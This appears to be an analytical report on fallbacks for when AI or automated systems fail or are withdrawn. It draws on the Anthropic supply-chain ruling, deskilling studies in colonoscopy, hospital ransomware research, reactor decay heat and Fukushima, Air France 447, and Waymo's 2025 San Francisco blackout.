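The courts have split over the ban. In August, a federal judge in California struck down the designation under one of the two laws, calling it unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, so the Pentagon may keep removing Claude (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The first law concerns sabotage by an adversary, while the second covers manipulation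 by any person and, as the court reads it, requires no hostile intent.

Anthropic has challenged the September ruling, but contractors remain exposed unless it wins, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). They don't have to remove Claude until a contracting officer tells them to in writing. A contractor that waits for that instruction before looking for a replacement may have much less than 211 days.

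### Correcting a model without withdrawing it

A provider that finds a problem in a model already on sale can often take milder measures than withdrawing it, which O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) call *deployment corrections*. Anthropic used several in June and July. It limited who could use Mythos 5 and added the classifier to limit what Fable 5 would do. It also capped most subscribers' use of Fable 5 at half their weekly allowance until 7 July, although it did not present the cap as a safety measure.

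Deployers need a different fallback for each kind of restriction. If the provider restricts who can use a model, a firm may have to move work between employees, which would have been difficult in June because many security and engineering teams include foreign nationals. If the provider blocks certain requests, the firm needs another model only for those, but it has to notice which ones are blocked. If the provider caps use, the firm must decide which work gets the best model and which can go to a weaker one.

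All these measures depend on the provider controlling access. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer has no practical way to restrict or recall the copies. This makes the bank's local model a dependable fallback, but it also means the developer could not recall it if it had a dangerous flaw.

### Requiring a safe fallback

Under a proposal known as *safe fallback*, regulators would require AI providers to prepare in advance for switching customers to weaker, more trusted models. For example, a provider might learn that its newest model is helping to plan cyberattacks, while many companies use that model to defend their networks. The provider would send its customers a fallback notice and route their requests to an older model, using instructions it had already adapted and tested. It might also watch more closely for misuse, and customers could call in human experts.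 The provider would restore the newer model once it had fixed the problem.

Providers may need to be required to have a tested fallback because their incentives work against preparing one. If a shutdown would stop hospitals and payment systems, a provider will hesitate to order one even when the danger is serious. A tested fallback makes an early shutdown less disruptive. Without a requirement, a provider would probably spend too little on a fallback, because it keeps the profits from running the model while other people would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. Governments require hospitals to have backup power for similar reasons.

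The older model may share the flaw, and Anthropic's tests in June suggest how easily that can happen. Opus 4.8 could also find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so switching users to it would not have helped if those vulnerabilities had been officials' only concern. But officials said they feared abilities that only Mythos-class models had, and a weaker model is safer in that case because it lacks those abilities. An older model gives much less protection against a problem that comes from shared training data or software. The provider therefore has to test the older model for the specific fault before relying on it, which takes time in an emergency unless the tests are ready.

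The gap between the newest models and the trusted one could also widen every year. If the best model's error rate halves every year, a fallback that matches it today and never changes will make eight times as many errors as the best model in three years. How much this matters depends on the task. A model that drafts acceptable discharge letters today will probably still do so in three years, but one that detects fraud may become less accurate as criminals change their methods. Providers could add newer models to the trusted list, but they would need good evidence that those models are safe, and some of the trust in an older model comes from years of use without a disaster.

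Idle capacity is expensive, but a provider needs less of it to replace a withdrawn model than to recover from a hardware failure. Suppose a provider runs its main model on 1,000 servers, and the fallback needs a quarter as much computing per request. The fallback would need 250 spare servers to take over all the work immediately. If only a tenth of requests support critical services, 25 spare servers could handle those while engineers load the fallback onto the machines freed by the withdrawn model. After a data centre fire there would be no freed machines, so the provider would need all 250 spare servers at another site.

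The requirement would also leave part of the work to deployers. A provider can keep an older model running and route requests to it, but it does not know what a particular hospital considers a correct discharge letter. The hospital would have to test the older model on its own letters and decide in advance how many extra mistakes its staff could catch.

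## Returning the work to people

When no other model or program can take over, an organisation's staff have to do the work. This fallback is easy to write into a plan, but it works only if enough staff can still do the job without the AI and know enough about the current situation to step in. Shelby calls a manual fallback "fictional" if the firm has closed the old process or let it deteriorate, and advises firms to test the fallback by running the service manually.

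The weak point differs from job to job. A contact centre that loses its AI assistant will probably run short of staff first. For a doctor who examines patients one at a time, skill is the greater worry. A control-room operator may have the skill but not know what the plant has been doing for the past hour.

### What automation leaves for people

The classic account of the problem is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator, who also has to take over when something goes wrong. The operator therefore has to handle the hardest cases without the practice that easier ones used to provide.

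Bainbridge argued that experienced operators who have spent a long time watching a machine do the job may perform like beginners. When moving a process to a new setting, they may overshoot in both directions, where they would once have made a few well-timed adjustments. This makes it hard to tell whether a strange reading comes from the original fault or from a clumsy attempt to correct it. Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often, and classroom teaching without practice is a poor replacement.

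Even a skilled person needs time to build awareness of a situation. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over because of an alarm does not have that time. The crew of Air France 447 faced this problem in 2009, and a remote assistant helping a driverless car can face it too.

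People cannot be relied on to notice a machine's failures by watching it. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not pay effective attention to a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Making them keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large. She concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously, but AI models often fail without obvious signs.

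Bainbridge's paper is an argument based on earlier research and gives no figures for how fast skills fade or how much practice would preserve them. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handled, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. The experiment used a small group in a simulator, so it cannot show how often these difficulties endanger real flights.

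### Losing a skill

Medicine provides some of the first evidence about AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspected growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. From then on, the examination date determined whether the tool was on, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

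The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI tool arrived with 648 done without it in the three months afterwards. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less focused when it is off.

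There are other possible explanations. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, nearly twice as many as in the first. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent looking. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had before without it. The AI may not have made up for their lower attention, but the patients or working conditions may also have changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned about other factors in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, stayed almost the same.

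A later trial in Norway found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) at least 5 millimetres across in 28.3% of examinations before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. However, the confidence interval allows for a fall to about 23%, so the trial did not rule out a sizeable loss.

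The trials also measured different situations. The Polish doctors worked with the AI on some days and without it on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear some time after doctors stop using the AI. If so, an outage would do the most harm in its first days, when staff are still used to having help, and the Polish study would be the better guide to that period.

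Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, called it a reassuring signal. But doctors can improve for many reasons over three years, and that improvement could hide a loss caused by AI.

### Never acquiring a skill

Bainbridge also worried that the next generation would lack the skills of the people who monitored automated plants in 1983, who had often run them by hand. A little practice may restore a lost skill, but people who never learned it need full training from someone who can still teach it.

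The seven less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial found larger polyps in 31.9% of examinations before using AI, 39.5% while using it and 36.3% afterwards. The first and last figures did not differ significantly after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The AI improved the doctors' results while it was on, but they showed no clear sign of having learned from it. An average of about 17 months passed between the first and last phases, long enough for a trainee to improve without AI. The trial had no comparison group training without AI, so there is no way to tell from it whether the tool slowed their learning. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

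Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested learning more directly in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigning programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant understood the library less well afterwards, and on average they were not significantly faster. Some still learned well, especially those who used the assistant to understand the code as well as to write it. The experiment covered one short task, so it is weak evidence of what programmers would learn over years of work.

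A firm can therefore lose its manual fallback through ordinary retirements, even if no individual employee gets any worse at the job. Checking the current staff's performance would not reveal this risk, so the firm also needs to know how many people learned the job before the AI arrived and when they are likely to leave.

### When hospitals lose their computers

Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's computers until the organisation pays. Hospitals hit by it often have to go back to paper without warning. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) estimates what happens to their patients, using records from Medicare, the US public health insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. An earlier version, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, covers 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021.

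In the first week of a ransomware attack on a hospital, the number of patients treated falls by 17–24%, and it recovers within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when the attack begins, in-hospital deaths rise by 34–38%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

The researchers compared patients who were already in hospital when staff discovered an attack with patients admitted in the previous five weeks who had left or died before the discovery. Comparing death rates at attacked hospitals with those elsewhere would be misleading, because the attacked hospitals were larger and already had higher death rates. Comparing new patients before and during an attack would also be misleading, because hospitals send ambulances elsewhere during an attack and end up with different patients.

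Patients who are still in hospital on any given day tend to be sicker than those who have gone home, so their death rate would be higher even without an attack. To find out how much higher, the researchers made the same comparison over the same dates at similar hospitals in the same state but outside the attacked hospital's region. They then subtracted one gap from the other, a method called *difference-in-differences*:

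effect of attack = gap at attacked hospitals − gap at comparison hospitals

In the appendix by Neprash and colleagues, the gap before adjustment for patients' characteristics was 2.77 percentage points at the comparison hospitals and 3.95 at the attacked ones. The difference of 1.18 points rises to 1.27 after adjustment for age, illness and type of treatment. When the researchers used hospitals that were attacked later as the comparison, the estimate was 1.40. At the last two estimates, an attack causes about one extra death in hospital for every 70 to 80 patients already there.

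The method assumes that the two gaps would have been equal without an attack. Nobody can test that directly, but the researchers checked whether attacks came at unusual times. None of ten measures from the week before, including patient numbers and death rates, predicted when an attack would come.

The estimate of 1.27 points is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 2.1. The earlier version used a broader set of comparison hospitals and found an increase of 0.77 points, which was not quite statistically significant at the 5% level. It also found no similar increase in deaths within 30 days, so some of the extra hospital deaths may have been of patients who would otherwise have died soon after going home. Neprash told New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) that dying in a hospital is still very unlikely.

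The study cannot separate the effects of poor manual skills from those of missing equipment and information. Revenue from outpatient imaging fell by 44% in the first week, which suggests that many scanners were unavailable. An AI outage might leave scanners and patient records working and do much less harm. But attacked hospitals treated fewer patients even though their number of clinicians did not change noticeably compared with other hospitals, so having the usual number of staff was not enough to maintain the usual service.

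Nearby hospitals took in most of the displaced patients, and the researchers found no significant rise in deaths there. This is encouraging for a failure at one hospital. But if all the hospitals in a region used the same AI system and it failed, they would all be short of capacity at the same time.

### How many people it takes

Suppose a firm receives 10,000 customer contacts a day. Its AI handles 8,000 and its staff handle 2,000, though staff can handle 3,000 with overtime and cancelled leave. If the AI fails for two days, 7,000 contacts go unhandled each day, leaving a backlog of 14,000.

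If the AI has no spare capacity when it returns, it handles its usual 8,000 contacts a day. With staff still working at their limit, the firm can deal with 11,000 a day, 1,000 more than arrive. Clearing the backlog from the two-day outage then takes another 14 days, so staff have to work at 150% of their normal rate for 16 days in a row. If they can keep that up for only five days, 11,000 contacts will still be waiting when they return to normal hours.

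| Change to the example | Backlog after two days | Days to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14,000 | 14 |
| Staff return to normal hours when the AI returns | 14,000 | Never |
| The AI can run 10% above its normal rate afterwards | 14,000 | About 8 |
| Reserve staff handle another 1,000 a day until the backlog clears | 12,000 | 6 |
| Half of customers can wait or help themselves during the outage, and never need a reply | 4,000 | 4 |

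The calculation assumes that each customer makes contact only once and keeps waiting. If more than about 7% of those waiting get in touch again each day, and each repeat takes as much work as a new contact, the backlog grows instead of shrinking. Customers who give up shorten the backlog, but some of them may have had urgent problems.

Reducing demand helps more here than adding people. If each employee normally handles 50 contacts a day, the firm has 40 staff and would need another 160 to replace the AI completely. At £35,000 each, the extra staff would cost £5.6 million a year to cover an outage that might last two days. But if only 2,000 contacts a day are urgent, the existing staff can handle all of them. The firm has to identify those contacts without the AI, perhaps with a recorded menu or a short form.

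### Practice, reserves, rehearsals and tools

Bainbridge's simplest remedy was to let operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift. The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that this is enough. After AI was introduced there, 47% of colonoscopies were still done without it, which is far more practice than most employers would allow, but detection in those examinations fell. If AI caused the fall, the problem was probably how doctors worked when it was off rather than too little practice without it.

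Practising without AI can also leave the people being served worse off. In the Danish trial *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of patients with AI and 46.6% without it. At those rates, doctors would find adenomas in about one fewer patient for every eight examinations they did without AI for practice. In Norway the experienced doctors did no better with AI, so practising without it would have made little difference to their patients. A hospital should measure the difference for its own doctors before deciding how often they practise on real patients.

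Doctors could also practise on recorded examinations, or give their own answer before seeing the AI's. Budzyń and colleagues suggest studying methods of this kind, known as cognitive forcing, but did not test any. Answering first still lets the patient benefit from the AI, and its main drawback is the extra time it takes. It works better for a still image, which a doctor can look at twice, than for a live procedure.

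Reserve staff fill a shortage quickly but are expensive if they have no other work. Employees in other departments who have done the job before are a cheaper reserve. In the contact-centre example, 20 of them would handle the extra 1,000 contacts a day. They need current passwords and recent practice, and their departments have to manage without them for eight days, two during the outage and six while the backlog is cleared.

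A full rehearsal tests people, skill and awareness together. If the contact centre is open for ten hours a day and turns off its AI for one hour, about 1,000 contacts arrive in that hour and staff working at their limit answer 300. The remaining 700 take most of a day to clear if staff keep working at that rate. The firm learns whether staff can log in, find customers' records and recognise urgent cases, but not whether they could keep going for 16 days.

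Simulators let people practise without disrupting real work. According to Bainbridge, a very basic simulator can teach how a process behaves, but training fast and accurate reactions requires a realistic one, which is expensive. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommended teaching general problem-solving, using rare events that the trainer knows about and the trainee does not. There is little evidence that rehearsals reduce harm in real outages. McGlave and colleagues recommend incident planning to make attacks less severe, but they did not compare hospitals that had rehearsed with those that had not.

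Manual tools are usually the cheapest remedy to start with. Paper forms help only if staff also have the information they need to fill them in. During the 2020 attack on Universal Health Services, an American hospital chain, one employee said staff had no access to patients' files or history. An up-to-date summary of each patient, stored where the main system's failure cannot affect it, would give staff some of this information. A contact centre could keep a similar list of open cases, including anything promised in the AI's replies but not yet done. Bainbridge supported a comparable arrangement for factories, in which displays wired directly to the equipment would show the most important readings and computer screens would show only the finer detail.

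A firm with little money could begin with the list and the one-hour rehearsal, then pay for practice or reserve staff depending on what goes wrong. More training will not help much if staff know what to do but cannot keep up, and hiring more people with the same training will not help if staff have enough time but make mistakes.

### Skills that may not be worth keeping

Some automated services are so much better than the manual version that preserving the old skill makes little sense. Suppose a hospital with the Danish detection rates has no access to its AI for 1% of examinations, and that relying on the AI has made its doctors six percentage points worse without it, as the Polish study suggests. Average detection would be 58.9% (0.99 × 59.1 + 0.01 × 40.6), compared with 46.6% if the hospital never used AI. Preventing the loss of skill would add only 0.06 points. Most colonoscopies can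 also wait a few days, so the hospital could postpone them when the AI is unavailable.

The Danish figures may overstate the AI's benefit because, as Budzyń and colleagues point out, doctors in such trials who have become used to AI may perform worse in the unaided group. But even a true benefit of only two points would be more than thirty times the 0.06 points lost to fading skills.

In other cases, even well-trained people could not do all the work by hand. A bank that uses AI to check a million payments a day cannot keep enough staff to read them all. It could keep a small team to check the largest payments and use a rule-based program to delay the riskiest of the rest. The bank can afford to keep that team in practice, and doing so would guard against the most damaging losses.

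The argument is weaker for work that cannot wait. An emergency department may lose its AI for only a few hours a year, but patients who arrive in those hours need care at once, and averaging the harm over the year hides how much worse their chances are. The argument is also weaker if a single failure could last for weeks. The same 1% could be many short interruptions or one long outage, and only the long one requires people who can run the service.

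Skilled people also help to notice when an AI is getting worse. But Bainbridge noted that people cannot check every decision of a computer that works faster and considers more information than they do, so they can judge only whether its results seem acceptable. In colonoscopy, laboratory tests can show whether a growth that the AI marked was an adenoma, but they cannot detect an adenoma that nobody removed. A hospital could have a few doctors regularly review recordings without the AI's marks to look for growths it missed. Those doctors would stay in practice and could teach others if the AI became unavailable for a long time.

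## Safe states in nuclear plants, aircraft and driverless cars

The harder it is for a machine to stop safely, the more its fallback has to do. A hospital can postpone a colonoscopy while its AI tool is down. Operators can stop a nuclear reactor's chain reaction in seconds, but they then have to keep cooling the fuel. An airliner has to keep flying until it reaches a runway. A driverless car can stop almost anywhere, but it can block an ambulance if it stops in the wrong place.

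### A reactor stays hot after shutdown

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms in a chain reaction. To stop the reaction, operators insert control rods, which absorb the neutrons that sustain it. In many reactors electromagnets hold the rods up, so this part of the shutdown is fail-safe because the rods drop in by themselves if the power fails. But the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and go on releasing heat, called *decay heat*, which operators cannot switch off. *Reactor Operation Summary*, from a US Department of Energy handbook, puts it at 5–6% of the reactor's full thermal power just after shutdown. The engineer Touran (2011) gives 6–7%.

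Engineers can estimate how decay heat falls over time with the Way–Wigner approximation:

P ÷ P₀ = 0.066 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

P is the decay heat, P₀ is the reactor's thermal power before shutdown, t is the time since shutdown, and T is how long the reactor had been running, with both times in seconds. The second term lowers the result for a reactor that ran only briefly, because such a reactor has built up fewer long-lived fragments.

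For example, a reactor with a thermal power of 3,000 MW that has run for a year, or about 31.5 million seconds, still produces about 32 MW of heat an hour after shutdown. At that point t is 3,600, so the first term is 0.194 and the second is 0.032. The difference is 0.163, and multiplying it by 0.066 gives 0.0107, or just over 1% of full power. The table gives the results for other times, and how much water the heat could boil away if the water were already at boiling point and at normal pressure.

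| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Decay heat | Water boiled away per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 4.0% | 119 MW | 189 tonnes |
| 1 hour | 1.1% | 32 MW | 51 tonnes |
| 8 hours | 0.6% | 19 MW | 31 tonnes |
| 1 day | 0.5% | 14 MW | 23 tonnes |
| 1 week | 0.3% | 8 MW | 12 tonnes |
| 30 days | 0.1% | 4 MW | 7 tonnes |

These figures are rough. Argonne National Laboratory's *Thermal Decay Heat* says that the constants in such formulas vary by several percent, and that the results tend to be too high, by up to a factor of two. An overestimate is safer than an underestimate when planning how much cooling a plant needs in the first days after shutdown. For fuel that has cooled for months, *Thermal Decay Heat* recommends other formulas. It also questions whether the formula should be named after Way and Wigner, because it does not seem to appear in the papers of theirs that a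 standard handbook cites for it. The formula covers only the heat from the fragments of split atoms. Yoshida's *Behavior of Spent LWR Fuel Decay Heat* separately counts the heat from elements heavier than uranium that build up in the fuel.

The safe state of a reactor is "shut down and cooled". A reactor can shut down in seconds, but keeping it cool requires water and usually electricity for the pumps. Without cooling, the fuel can melt within hours or days, depending on the type of reactor.

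### Defence in depth and the flood at Fukushima

Nuclear engineers protect the cooling with *defence in depth*, a series of protective layers, each meant to limit the harm if the one before it fails. The International Atomic Energy Agency describes five levels. The first prevents faults, and the second detects and corrects them. The third consists of safety systems such as emergency cooling. The fourth limits the damage if the fuel begins to melt, and the fifth protects people outside the plant, for instance by evacuation. Redundancy, by contrast, adds backups within one layer, such as a second diesel generator. Both lose their value if a single event can defeat several protections at once.

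On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan from the electricity grid. The three reactors that were running shut down automatically, and the diesel generators started as planned. Around 50 minutes later, when decay heat was still above 1% of full power, a tsunami more than twice as high as the plant's designers had allowed for hit the site. Seawater flooded generators, batteries and the switchgear that distributes power, and it wrecked the pumps that drew cooling water from the sea. Twelve of the plant's 13 emergency generators could no longer supply power, including a few that had stayed dry but whose switchgear had flooded. The fuel in all three reactors melted over the following days. Yoshida regards decay heat as the central problem of the accident.

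The backups used different technologies but stood on the same low ground. For a flood of that height, the beta factor (the share of failures with a common cause) was close to 1, so a fourteenth generator in another basement would have added almost no protection. The generator that survived stood higher, in a separate building, and was air-cooled, so it did not depend on the seawater pumps. Operators used it to keep two other reactors at the site cool.

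In 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered American plants to prepare for losing all normal and emergency AC power after an extreme natural event. The industry responded with a three-stage strategy called FLEX. For the first hours, batteries and installed equipment, such as pumps that run on the reactor's own steam, keep the fuel cool. Staff then bring portable pumps and generators from elsewhere on the site and connect them at points prepared in advance. Later, more equipment arrives from off site, including from two national depots in Memphis and Phoenix that aim to reach any US plant within 24 hours. Each site keeps one more set of the main portable equipment than it has reactors, either in a strong building or in places far enough apart that one event is unlikely to destroy everything.

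FLEX prepares for the loss of cooling whatever the cause, so it depends less on someone predicting the right disaster. The first stage also makes the second easier. In the example above, decay heat falls from 32 MW after one hour to 19 MW after eight, so a crew that connects a pump after eight hours needs about 40% less water than one that connects it after one hour. But people still have to find the equipment, clear a path for it and attach the right hoses, possibly in the dark. No US plant has since been through anything like Fukushima, so the evidence that crews could do this comes mainly from drills and inspections.

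### An aircraft has to keep flying

An airliner has to be fail-operational. On an Airbus A330, the pilot's stick sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. The aircraft has three primary flight control computers and two secondary ones, according to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident investigation agency. Airbus made the two types *dissimilar*, with different processors and separately written software, so that one design fault is less likely to disable both. However, Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs can still fail together.

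The computers can also do less when they have less to go on. Airbus calls the rules that turn the pilot's commands into movements of the control surfaces *control laws*, and each step down removes some of the computers' help:

| Control law | What the stick does | Protection against a stall |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Commands how sharply the aircraft pitches up or down and how fast it rolls | Computers prevent a stall even if the pilot pulls the stick fully back |
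| Alternate 1 | The same as in normal law | A warning only |
| Alternate 2 | The same for pitch, but the stick moves the roll controls directly | A warning only |
| Direct | Moves the control surfaces directly | A warning only |

In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle (the *angle of attack*) to produce enough lift.

One cause of a step down is doubt about airspeed. The A330 measures airspeed with three Pitot probes, tubes that face into the airflow, and the primary computers normally use the middle reading. If one reading strays too far from the other two, the computers discard it and average the rest. If those two also disagree too much, the computers discard them and switch to alternate 2. They also switch if the value they are using drops by more than 30 knots in a second. This second check matters because comparing the probes fails when most of them are wrong. In BEA's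 example, ice in a probe could reduce a reading of 272 knots to 97. If two probes iced up in the same way, the middle reading would be 97, and the computers would discard the correct one.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit to rest. At 2:10:05 UTC the airspeed readings became inconsistent, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected and the aircraft switched to alternate law 2, a flight control mode with fewer automatic protections. Such blockages usually last only a minute or two, and the aircraft was still flyable. The procedure for unreliable airspeed was essentially to hold a known pitch angle and engine thrust until the readings returned.

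The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up instead. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed, and 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, a continuous stall warning began. He kept commanding nose-up for most of the remaining flight. The aircraft had already stalled when the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the disconnection. Its angle of attack was soon around 40 degrees, and BEA thought only an extremely determined crew with a good grasp of the situation might have recovered. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, and everyone on board died.

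The step down to alternate law worked as Airbus had designed it to, removing protections that relied on bad data and giving control to the pilots. But the crew never mentioned the stall warning aloud, and BEA suggests several reasons why they may not have noticed or believed it. An altitude alert had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the stall warning. The co-pilot may have thought the aircraft was flying too fast, and he may have shared a common belief that this type of aircraft could not stall, which is true in normal law but not in alternate law.

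The aircraft's equipment contributed to the failure by making the crew's task harder. The flight director, a pair of bars on the screen that guide the pilot, disappeared when valid speed readings were lost. It came back after some of the readings recovered and indicated a climb. The stall warning also switched off whenever all three measured speeds fell below 60 knots, because the angle-of-attack sensors are unreliable in such slow airflow. The warning could therefore stop when the stall was at its worst and start again if the pilot correctly lowered the nose to gain speed. The aircraft was still flyable when the computers handed over control, but its guidance was misleading and the crew had little time to work out what had changed.

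The accident also exposed a lack of diversity in the aircraft's probes. The five computers were of two kinds, but the three Pitot probes were all the same model, and ice crystals could block them all at once. In August 2009 Europe's aviation regulator told airlines with that manufacturer's probes on their A330s and A340s to replace at least two of the three on each aircraft with another manufacturer's.

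### A car that stops in the road

J3016, a document from the engineering standards body SAE International, defines levels of driving automation. It uses the term *minimal risk condition* for a stable, stopped state that a person or the automated system brings a car to, to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system requests it. At Level 4, the system has to reach this condition by itself. The standard allows anything from a stop in the car's own lane to a manoeuvre that takes it off the road.

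Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, objects that this sets no minimum for how safe the stopping place must be, and he has spent four years trying to add one. In his view, a car that pauses in a busy lane to wait for remote help, where a human driver would not stop, should arguably count as Level 3 rather than Level 4. Without a minimum, a company can say that its car has reached a minimal risk condition even while the car is blocking a fire engine.

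On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. More than 1,500 driverless taxis operated by Waymo, a sister company of Google, stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) puts Waymo's whole fleet at just over 2,500 cars across five areas, so the figure of 1,500 may count some cars more than once.

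Waymo was slow to stop the service. It told the San Francisco Chronicle at 4pm that it was still operating. The mayor texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46pm that a car was blocking a fire engine, and Waymo paused the service at 6pm, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). The mayor was still asking at about 8:24pm whether the cars were off the roads.

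Waymo says its cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. The company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge in requests for confirmation created a backlog. Waymo had introduced the check as a precaution when it had far fewer cars, and the check had worked during smaller power cuts. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars quoted by Fortune (2025), called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure, and thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble started.

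Such a backlog can stop most of a fleet. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars and ten remote assistants, who each take two minutes per request and so can handle 300 an hour between them. If each moving car normally needs help once every ten hours, the assistants receive about 100 requests an hour, well within their capacity. If a power cut raises the rate to one request per moving car per hour, the fleet initially generates 1,000 an hour. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue stops growing once only 300 cars are moving. The other 700 stand in the road, each for more than two hours on average. To keep up, the company would need more than three times as many assistants, or it could tell most of the cars to park while they can still move.

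Other causes are possible. Before Waymo gave its explanation, Smith suggested that the cars might have lost contact with the assistants or rejected their advice, or that the company might have managed the queue badly. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage did knock out mobile phone networks, which Waymo's account does not mention. Some robotaxis also blocked others, so assistants may have needed to free the cars in a particular order. Whatever the mix of causes, a single power cut left the cars needing help, jammed the streets that recovery crews had to use, and weakened the networks that carry remote assistance.

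### The response since the power cut

Waymo resumed service a day later. Two days after that, it said it was rolling out an update that gives cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out. California's two regulators of driverless taxis, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the Public Utilities Commission, said they were looking into the incident. The DMV was also writing standards for remote drivers. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Reuters that federal rules should require backup remote operations for a catastrophic failure, according to Cyprus Mail.

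At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo apologised and said it had given its emergency hotline staff more training and set up a system for deciding which problems to handle first. City officials complained that the company had taken almost an hour to respond in one case. Both sides agreed that the cars relied too much on firefighters and police to move them. Waymo would not disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many cars it has per remote operator, or when it would add capacity, SFCTA reports. Outsiders need the number of cars per operator to judge whether the fleet could cope with another surge.

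In November 2026 Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars could not get through streets flooded by a storm and caused traffic jams (Campbell 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Better information about power cuts would not have helped. A fleet needs a plan, equivalent to FLEX, for many cars getting stuck at once for any reason. The plan could include a rule that automatically stops new trips when the queue for help reaches a set length, so that nobody has to make that decision during a blackout.

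In a separate matter the day before the flood, the DMV had barred Waymo from California's freeways after its cars drove through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The regulator cited an imminent hazard, KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports. Such an order puts a whole fleet into a more restricted mode at once, and works well if the cars can still do most of their trips on other roads.

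None of this shows that driverless cars are more dangerous than human drivers. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, notes that Waymo's data show far fewer serious injury crashes, but also summarises a CNN investigation that found new problems, including disruption to emergency services. Crash counts would miss most of the harm on 20 December because they would not include a stationary car that delays an ambulance.

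### Time, practice and the return to service

A fallback that people have to operate suits a reactor better than an aircraft. Batteries and falling decay heat can give a nuclear crew hours to connect a pump. The pilots of Air France 447 took their aircraft outside its safe limits within a minute. A driverless car can stop in seconds, but it then matters how long it blocks the road. A planner should compare the time available in each case with how long the fallback took in a realistic drill, including the time people need to understand what has happened.

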